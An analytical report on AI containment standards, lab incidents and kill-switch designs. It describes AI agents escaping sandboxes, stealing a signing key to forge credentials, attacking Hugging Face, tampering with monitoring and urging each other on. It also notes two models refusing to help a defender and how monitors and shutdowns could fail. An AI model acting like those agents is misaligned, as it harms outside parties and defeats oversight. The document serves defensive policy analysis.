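Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the result was ambiguous. More powerful models also exist by the time such trials end.

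Anthropic's other two reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that one company might find it impossible to put the higher safeguards in place alone. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still uses "ASL-3" to refer to the protections on existing models, but the company no longer plans to define further levels. It calls a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and says developers should instead make a strong argument that their models are safe. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

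Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain known kinds of these weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. CB-1 calls for the ASL-3 protections.

CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapons, and Anthropic redefined it in May. Under the February definition, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help a capable team, such as a moderately resourced one with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now a model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to complete the whole process, from designing a weapon to releasing it, when the team would otherwise have needed one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts. The damage now need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

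The revision therefore lowered the threshold for damage but probably raised the threshold for ability. A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing its star scientist could have met the standard in February but might not meet it now. In a review of how companies rate their models, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 protections equivalent to ASL-3 but judged it below CB-2.

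The remaining two thresholds come closer to containment. One covers AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets, which might sabotage something important, such as the training of their successors, and the other covers systems that could automate AI research. For both, Anthropic recommends that the industry restrict and monitor what its AI systems do internally. For the first, Anthropic itself plans to describe its monitoring and the level of risk in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low."

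### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a promise to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is under control, and Anthropic still has to catch up with them.

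That leaves out the case Anthropic says it is preparing for, in which rivals are close behind with weak safeguards. "Highly capable" also sets a high bar. In the July 2026 version, it means roughly a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or that helps double the pace of AI progress. A model that is only very good at breaking into computers would not trigger the promise.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a company that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* accepts part of this and argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That seems fair, but the change takes the policy further from biosafety, where a committee would not relax BSL-3 because another laboratory was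 ignoring it.

Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses. It added a sentence to its policy in April to make this clear, and by July it had also written that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. It paused some of its testing and training that summer. Outsiders can no longer predict from the policy when Anthropic will pause again.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

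The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two grades. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. A model is Critical if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards in place during development. The company's first framework, from 2023, also had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, which the blogger Zvi liked in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

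According to Marshall and colleagues, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry and treated it as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and confirmed the rating in a September post titled *Path to Astra*.

Critical works rather like a biosafety level, because it applies inside the laboratory as well as to what leaves it. High applies much less inside the laboratory. The July breach came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule about release hardly applied to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, has a similar gap. It covers models that the company has deployed externally, and covers internal models only in some cases, to address the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

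Google DeepMind sets separate critical capability levels for different dangers. Each is the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The company also sets an alert threshold below each level. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes its rule that internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below the critical level but added precautions anyway.

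An early alert is a sensible answer to Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity, since the company can start work before it is certain. But the alert still depends on testing the model first, and the leaks of 2026 happened during testing.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, each based on the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights.

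| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable institutions, such as leading intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those same institutions |

RAND's security levels do not specify which models need which protection, so companies have to decide that themselves. Google DeepMind pairs its critical capability levels with RAND's levels. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models reach CB-2, but it promises only to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to apply them to more kinds of use. Anthropic quotes RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

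Defenses against the theft of model weights, such as limits on outgoing data, also hinder self-exfiltration. RAND's ratings may not apply to that threat, however, because the attackers RAND considers mostly have to break in, while an agent under test is already inside and may be running a few network connections away from its own weights.

Better protection for weights would also have done little to prevent the year's breaches. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without moving their weights. Even if a company guarded a model's weights very well, the model could still use an open connection to break into someone else's computers.

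### Whether these schemes contain the model

The schemes are much stronger on outsiders than on the model itself, and most of them become strict only at release.

| Scheme | Protection from outsiders | Containment of the model | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | Filters against misuse; security against theft | Indirect, through limits on access to weights | While Anthropic stores or offers the model |
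| Anthropic's version 3 | ASL-3 or better | Internal monitoring, which it describes in Risk Reports | Public models, and internal ones that add significant risk |
| OpenAI's High | Safeguards against misuse and theft | Little | Mainly before release |
| OpenAI's Critical | The same, to a higher standard | Yes, though OpenAI worked out many of the details only in August 2026 | During development as well |
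| Google DeepMind's critical levels | Safeguards against misuse; a RAND level for the weights | Partial | Mainly before release |
| RAND's SL1 to SL5 | Theft only | Makes copying harder; no limit on what an agent does | As long as the weights exist |

Almost a decade earlier, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, had proposed light, medium and heavy containment for researchers testing an AI whose motives they did not trust. They recommended several different kinds of barrier, so that one flaw would not defeat them all, and tripwires to detect escape attempts. They searched public records of security flaws and found critical ones, all less than two years old, in every major sandboxing product they looked at.

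Much of their paper assumes a machine smarter than people, but two of its warnings fit the events of July 2026 fairly well. One is that researchers will break containment rules that get in the way of their work, so a container has to be convenient as well as strong. OpenAI's shared package service was a convenience of this kind. The other is that disconnecting an AI from the internet does not protect the monitoring or the test results from tampering, which some of OpenAI's agents tried. Babcock and colleagues also saw containment as temporary, a way to give people time to test and improve an AI until they can trust it without a container.

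The companies' later standards adopted little of this. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported every score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

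Stelling and colleagues define containment measures as security controls that prevent theft or self-exfiltration. They count these as part of "risk treatment," along with safeguards against misuse and processes that give positive evidence of safety. The median score for risk treatment was 21%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. They single out protection against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped," because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

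These grades are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring takes subjective judgment. Their definition of containment covers a model that copies itself out but not an agent that attacks a third party while its weights stay in place, so a perfect containment score would not have ruled out the Hugging Face breach.

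### What Anthropic changed after July

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its own security and had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. But this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

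Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations while it built more safeguards. A new classifier monitors for an agent that aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger sandboxes and used its own models to look for holes in them.

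Every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now agree to a set of practices, most of which answer a specific failure from the summer:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task look for other ways to succeed.
- The prompt tells the model what it must not do. It does not make claims about the environment, such as that there is no internet, which may turn out to be false.
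- The model first tries to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- A monitor follows each run live and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

The first of these would probably have prevented Anthropic's own three breaches. For tests that need internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. This safeguard is weaker, and the British institute's tests in July showed why that matters.

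To find out why models behave this way, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company had found such flaws before, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff let the June run continue.

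Better training is the AI counterpart of weakening a germ. Biologists can often handle a weakened strain at a lower containment level, but they have to show that it is weak. Anthropic concedes in its later assessment of the incidents that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with a misconfigured environment and no permitted solution. Until tests like that have a record of predicting real behavior, better training gives labs little reason to loosen the sandbox.

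US Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers shows that its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. That is probably true of the old arrangements, since Anthropic found the breaches only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. The live monitors are a direct response, though their record is still short.

### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI made larger changes to its research environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, for the latest models it meant to deploy, the company spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network limits and removed shared services that might have flaws,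 a category that included the package service.

Its new alert rule looks like the most useful change. If a monitor reports that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have needed a firm reason to continue the June run, which went on because nobody had a firm reason to stop it. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first shutdowns, and the rule could have prevented most of the damage to OpenAI's research network.

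The rule is also graded by capability. It applies to training and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools once it suspected that Astra was Critical. This is close to a containment level, since a capability threshold triggers a fixed response. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

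In September OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a further layer to the existing standards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

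*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews training runs. The team responsible for a run argues that its training methods, sandbox and monitoring are adequate. Another employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff fail to acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that undermines the team's argument triggers a plan for pausing every run that depends on that argument.

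This procedure might have caught the weakness in July's test. Someone writing a dissent on 7 July would have known that agents had taken over the package service less than two weeks earlier, and could have asked why tens of thousands of agents were about to share it again. Whether the procedure worked would depend largely on whether that person felt free to ask. The reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI, and they also have models to ship. The company plans to give auditors enough access to check the argument, which would help if the auditors were independent.

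The August measures did not hold completely. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that in September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and that the company paused training of its most capable models. The leak was much smaller than July's, but it came after weeks of work on this kind of barrier.

By November OpenAI had settled on a stricter rule. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it considers it responsible to train frontier models without any live internet access, and it now cuts whole clusters of machines off from the network. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to get out or to contact agents they should not be able to reach. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. This scheme resembles a biosafety manual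 more closely than any other published scheme does, because it starts with the laboratory.

### Proposals for shared and compulsory levels

Companies can withdraw any of these measures, or fail to apply them without outsiders knowing. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the developer still decides what to put in the framework.

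Proposals for shared rules have so far not included fixed containment levels. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI called in December 2026 for thresholds at which every laboratory would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. The first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify where it would lie or how a laboratory would pass.

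A compulsory scheme could be fairly simple because most of its parts already exist. The sketch below uses the names of the 2017 grades and, apart from the outside inspector, only measures that Anthropic or OpenAI adopted in 2026.

| Grade | Work it would cover | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Tests without tools, or of a released model with its filters on | An ordinary sandbox; automated review of a sample of transcripts |
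| Medium | Training or testing a new frontier model with tools | No internet access; a check of the network before each run; live monitoring with a deadline for answering alerts |
| Heavy | Hacking tests with filters off, or any work on a model that may be Critical | All of the above, plus no shared services, a supervised escape attempt beforehand, and a written safety case with a dissent |

The grade here depends mainly on the type of work, as it often does in biology. This avoids part of the ambiguity that led Anthropic to abandon its higher levels. It is hard to establish whether a model could replace a leading weapons scientist, but a lab can check its records to see if a tester has turned off the filters and asked for a break-in. OpenAI's July test would have been graded Heavy when it was planned, before anyone knew what the research model could do.

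Cost is a serious objection. OpenAI's extra 20% applies to a very large computing bill, and Help Net Security reports that the higher standards significantly delayed frontier research. A small company might be unable to afford the Heavy grade, though few run tests that would need it. Compulsory rules would ease part of the burden, because each company would know that its domestic rivals had to spend the money too. Foreign rivals could ignore the rules unless their own governments adopted them.

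Anthropic's complaint about rigid lists also has some merit. A checklist written in early 2026 would probably have required a sandbox with no direct internet connection. An inspector using it would have passed OpenAI's July test and missed the package service. A safety case is better at catching such gaps because someone has to argue that there is no other way out of the sandbox. But someone can also use a clever argument to excuse a missing precaution, which is harder to do with a list. It seems sensible to combine a safety case with a short list of precautions that cannot be waived, such as testing the network before each run.

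Babcock and colleagues' worry about inconvenience also applies to inspectors. If the Heavy grade is slow enough, staff will be tempted to describe a test as Medium. Researchers face the same temptation when they fill in biosafety forms, so biosafety committees review projects before they start. An AI committee would need at least one member who understands sandboxes and does not work for the company.

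## What a kill switch for AI would consist of

When containment fails, someone has to stop the agent. Proposals for doing this borrow from two long-established devices for stopping machines. One is the emergency stop, which guarantees that a machine will halt soon after somebody presses a button. Engineers normally wire it separately from the machine's ordinary controls, so that a fault in the controls cannot also disable the button.

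With a dead man's switch, the machine runs only while a person keeps doing something, such as holding down a lever. In the United States, the blades of a walk-behind lawnmower must stop within three seconds of the user letting go. The switch is meant to stop the machine if the operator collapses or walks away, even if nobody else notices, but it does not ensure that the operator is paying attention. In 2003 a train driver near Sydney died of a heart attack at the controls, and his body kept the pedal pressed down. Many modern trains therefore sound a buzzer every minute or so and brake automatically if the driver does not respond.

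OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts works like an emergency stop, because an employee still has to act. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test if the staff it pages don't answer quickly, which is much closer to the buzzer on a train. Neither is a single button for AI. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that a factory has "one big switch," but that for AI this is still more "an aspiration than a reality."

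### From throttling to cutting the power

NDTV Profit, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes an AI shutdown as several layers of intervention, including blocking users, removing internet access, and reducing or freezing computing resources. The table lists six such controls, from mildest to most drastic.

| Control | Who holds it | What it stops | What it leaves running | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
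| Throttling | Developer; cloud company | Very fast or large-scale activity | Everything, more slowly | Little; users wait longer |
| Blocking users | Developer | Requests from customers and their agents | The developer's own tests and internal use | Products that depend on the model |
| Revoking credentials and network access | Developer; owners of outside services the agent has logins for | The agent's reach into other systems | The agent, inside its sandbox | Other work that uses the same logins or connection |
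| Halting agents | Developer | Chosen runs or tasks | Other agents, and programs already planted elsewhere | Tasks left half done |
| Freezing computing | Developer; cloud company | Every program on the chosen machines | Copies on other machines | All other work on those machines |
| Cutting power | Whoever runs the data centre | Everything in the building | Copies elsewhere; the weights also survive on disk | Unsaved work, and other customers' services |

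A throttle limits how many requests an agent can make, or how much computing it gets. Its main use is to give people more time to respond. OpenAI's agents went from one Hugging Face machine to several clusters in under 13 hours, and at a tenth of the speed the same steps would have taken more than five days. A throttle is also a suitable response to an ambiguous alarm, such as the one on 27 June.

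Blocking users is a proven control, at least for a model that its developer hosts. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026. During that time, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, held top benchmark positions among the models still available. Withdrawing a hosted model may therefore send its users to an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. Blocking users would not have helped against the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were working for OpenAI's own testers.

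OpenAI's experience suggests that revoking credentials is not a quick job. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used as message boards. Agents had also stolen a signing key, the secret that a service uses to mark its login passes as genuine, and had used it to make new passes and regain administrator access on 19 July. A full revocation has to replace the keys as well as the accounts, because anyone with a key can still make new passes after the accounts are deleted.

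Cutting network access has a similar problem. After gaining control of part of OpenAI's research network on 19 July, agents created new gateways that could have let internet traffic reach some internal machines. Staff who cut the known connections might have missed these. OpenAI is now adding controls meant to prevent a compromised system from changing its own network boundary, much like wiring an emergency stop separately.

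To halt the agents, staff have to stop the ones already running and prevent new launches, since a testing system may launch new agents as fast as staff stop the old ones. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked the test from starting at all. Even a complete halt would have left a script running on Hugging Face's servers, where agents had installed it to check for new commands every five seconds and send back the results. Without the agents, the script would have received no commands, but it would have kept checking until Hugging Face removed it.

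Halting an agent in the middle of useful work can also do damage. An agent moving records between two databases might have deleted them from one and not yet written them to the other. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that he would call a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate and safely degrade a system. He includes safe degradation for this reason or a similar one.

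Freezing the machines is useful when staff don't know which programs are dangerous, because it pauses everything. It can also keep the contents of memory for investigators, whereas a power cut wipes them. Cutting power is simple in principle, but data centres have batteries and generators designed to keep the machines running when the power fails. A power cut also leaves the weights on disk, so anyone with access can start the model again later.

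More drastic controls are not always more complete. Demolishing OpenAI's data centre would not have removed the script from Hugging Face's servers. Once an agent has reached an outside company's systems, that company has to help stop it, and can start only when it knows something is wrong.

### A signal that keeps chips running

Nitzberg suggests adding a dead man's switch to data-centre chips. Each chip would need to receive a keep-alive signal every minute, and without it "the system does not operate." An ordinary kill signal fails if an agent can block it, but an agent that blocked a keep-alive signal would stop its own chip. The method would also work on a copy of the agent that nobody had located, provided that the copy was running on such a chip and the people sending the signal were willing to stop other chips too.

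The chip would need a way to recognise a genuine message, most likely a digital signature. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep an escaped model running indefinitely. This is a serious weakness, because OpenAI's agents attacked the package service in the same way, by stealing a signing key and forging passes with it.

Reliability is a problem too. Suppose that a training run uses 100,000 chips and that one message in a million fails to arrive:

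100,000 chips × 1,440 minutes a day × 1/1,000,000 = 144 missed messages a day

If one missed message stopped a chip, the run would stop 144 times a day. A sensible design would tolerate several missed messages in a row, so a chip might keep running for ten minutes after the authorities stopped sending messages. That delay seems acceptable for most purposes.

NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, rejects the idea of a remote off switch. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it creates a single point whose failure could disable everything. NVIDIA's chips also run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. The company compares a built-in switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

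Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found flaws that could let outsiders tamper with the system, and the government's access reduced people's confidence in it.

NVIDIA had commercial reasons to take this position, because a company that wants to sell chips in both China and the United States can hardly tell either country that a foreign government might be able to turn them off. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the statement followed a summons from a Chinese regulator over alleged security risks in the chips. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that an American lawmaker had meanwhile proposed compulsory location checks and restrictions on starting up AI chips,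 to prevent smuggling into China.

Some of NVIDIA's arguments don't apply well to Nitzberg's proposal. He wants data-centre chips to depend on the signal, which would spare the chip inside a CT scanner but not a hospital that rents computing from a data centre. NVIDIA also objects mainly to controls that work without the owner's knowledge and consent, and a keep-alive signal could be public and written into the sales contract. But the single point of failure is a real problem, because an attacker who blocked the signal could stop a great deal of useful computing at once, without stealing any key.

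Several independent bodies could send the signal, and a message from any one of them would keep a chip running. An attacker trying to shut down chips would then have to block all of the bodies' messages. A government trying to stop a dangerous model would have to do the same, because a single body that refused to cooperate could keep the model running. If chips instead needed messages from every body, an attacker could shut them down by blocking just one. Any version would take years to have much effect because, according to NVIDIA, the chips already in use contain no such switch.

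### Where the model is running

A model on its developer's own servers is the easiest to stop, because the developer controls the accounts, the network and the power, and needs nobody's permission. But the developer needs an up-to-date list of what is running, which OpenAI seems to have lacked. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by the type of work, agent or task. If they work, a search that took ten days in July might take minutes.

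Serving a model through several cloud companies makes it harder to shut down, because engineers design such systems to survive the loss of any one part. NDTV Profit points out that shutting down hardware in one country often leaves the work running in another. The developer would first have to turn off the software that automatically moves work to healthy machines, then block requests, cancel the model's credentials and ask each cloud company to stop its share. The model keeps running until the slowest company finishes, so if three companies need 10 minutes, 20 minutes and six hours, it runs for six hours.

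The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that a developer can take a commercial model away from its customers. It is less clear how quickly anyone could do so in an emergency, or whether every internal copy would stop too. A developer could find out by rehearsing a shutdown with its cloud providers, perhaps on an old model that few customers still use.

The third case is a copy on a computer that nobody has located. Vermeer told Hall that existing security tools could isolate a system as long as defenders know where it is running, and here they don't. An open-weight model always presents this problem, because anyone may have downloaded it. Each owner can switch off their own copy, but nobody can recall the rest. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate the July attack, neither Z.ai nor any government could have turned it off remotely, which was good for Hugging Face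 but would be equally useful to someone with worse intentions.

### Global options against a rogue AI

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do alone and quickly if an AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the US government. He excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and examines three drastic options: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that fight the rogue system.

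A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which sends a surge of voltage through wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. To get a strong enough pulse, the weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up, and the strongest effects then cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so reaching a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions:

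0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

There would also have to be gaps between them, of unknown length, to let the atmosphere recover.

The pulse might not disable the AI's computers. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field to a tenth, and large computing centres may be shielded about as well. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack could black out whole regions while leaving many of the AI's computers intact. That would cripple the communications and electricity people needed to fight the AI. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that such an attack may not be a viable option.

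He describes three ways to shut down the internet:

- The companies that run its main backbone could all stop announcing routes to their networks, which would make nearly everything unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
- The United States could try to shut down the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters there. Stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, however, and an AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
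- People could disconnect the places where networks meet, along with undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some of it.

Any of these would interfere with finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial systems. They would slow the AI's spread without removing it, and people would then have to organise the removal without the internet.

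The remaining option is to release software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power that the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. These tools could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power, which might be a decisive advantage. But the plan is unappealing because a hunter independent enough to win might become a second self-spreading system that people could not control, and limits that kept it under control might make it lose.

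Vermeer finds the software tools more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. He suggests using the options in layers, starting with the software tools, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and nuclear explosions as a last resort. The layers could interfere with each other, since an internet shutdown would also cut off the hunters. He concludes that existing tools "may not offer effective solutions," so the priority should be to prevent such a crisis and to plan with other countries beforehand.

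The paper is exploratory and considers only the most extreme kind of rogue AI. For an escaped copy with ordinary abilities, each of these options would do far more harm than the copy itself. The realistic response would be slower and more local. Owners would check their machines, cloud companies would look for stolen computing power, and governments would share what they find. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on the government's response, in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

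### Whether there is time

A kill switch prevents a harm only if people can use it before the harm occurs. Measured from the moment a leak begins, the condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < time until harm

According to times recorded by OpenAI, agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, which left about 76½ hours to prevent the breach. The alert that led OpenAI to act came about 276 hours after the leak began. Staff took another 5½ hours to begin stopping the runs, and up to 30 more to block the test completely.

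276 + 5½ + 30 ≈ 312 hours, against 76½ available

Detection accounted for nearly all of the delay. If OpenAI had noticed the leak immediately, it could have taken the same roughly 35 hours to respond and still finished with more than a day and a half to spare. A faster off switch would not have helped, because the attack had ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

The June alert failed the condition at the decision stage. Two weeks' warning was ample, but better detection or execution doesn't help if the people who receive the alarm decide not to act.

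On 19 July staff had much less time. The alert came at 12:03, and by 14:43 agents were using stolen credentials to read secrets from OpenAI's own network. To protect the secrets, staff would have had to decide and act within two hours and 40 minutes. Under the new rule, unless they could show that the alarm was false, they would have had to start a pause by 12:33, with a little over two hours left to carry it out.

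OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but in July it took up to 35 hours to decide to act and block the test, so a day's warning might not have been enough. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and gives them another 30 to rule out a false alarm. If they meet those limits, they would have about 23 hours left to stop everything. Stopping the active runs would probably take much less time than that, but searching for every copy might not.

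A leak usually does several kinds of harm at different times, so a late stop can still be worthwhile. Stopping the agents on the evening of 11 July would not have protected the first secrets, but it could have prevented them from downloading private code on 13 July. Some harms leave almost no time to intervene, because an agent can send an email in a second and a kill switch cannot recall it.

For self-exfiltration, the time until harm depends partly on the speed of the connection. The Qwen model in Palisade's replication tests was a file of about 119 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit a second could move it in 16 minutes, which is less than the half hour OpenAI's staff have to judge an alert. At ten megabits a second, it would take more than 26 hours. The weights of a frontier model would generally take longer. A permanent limit on outgoing data therefore leaves more time to use a kill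 switch, because it slows the transfer even before anyone notices it.

Agents can also make decisions faster than a company can. In July, an agent paused because it doubted that it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and gave it six minutes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that safeguards need to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves." SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged a need for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures." It also mentions "guardian agents" that would watch other agents and contain them.

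An automatic stop removes most of the time spent deciding whether to halt, but it causes more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly halted one run in a thousand, it would interrupt dozens of harmless runs in a test as large as OpenAI's. Those interruptions seem a minor problem in a test, which staff can restart. They would do much more harm if the agent were managing a hospital's appointments, so an automatic stop is easier to justify inside the laboratory than outside it.

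### Attackers, customers and the people on call

NVIDIA's warning about hackers also applies to software switches. A control that can stop every copy of a model is valuable to an extortionist, a rival or a hostile state. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and treats the case for a compulsory switch as science fiction. In its opening scenario, a rogue AI changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. OpenAI's agents did not do this, but the secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for the security monitoring tool.

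A developer can already stop its own model, and an intruder with full administrator access could do the same, so a well-guarded switch need not add much danger. The risk grows if the law requires a new connection that lets outsiders operate the switch. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make abuse harder but would also slow the decision. A reasonable compromise might be to let one person on call halt a single test but require more approval to turn off a public service. The switch should also run on separate systems with separate passwords, just as a factory wires its emergency stop apart from its other controls.

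Hospitals and businesses depend on AI, which is a good reason to be careful about shutting down public models. A developer could reduce the harm by throttling the model first, or by moving customers to an older one while it investigated. But this concern has little to do with most lab leaks. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, so stopping it in June would have interrupted only some research.

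Defenders also need AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model in July after two Anthropic models refused to help. A general shutdown of commercial models during an attack would force every defender to do the same, while attackers kept using open-weight models. Organisations that rely on AI for security would be wise to keep a model on their own machines for emergencies.

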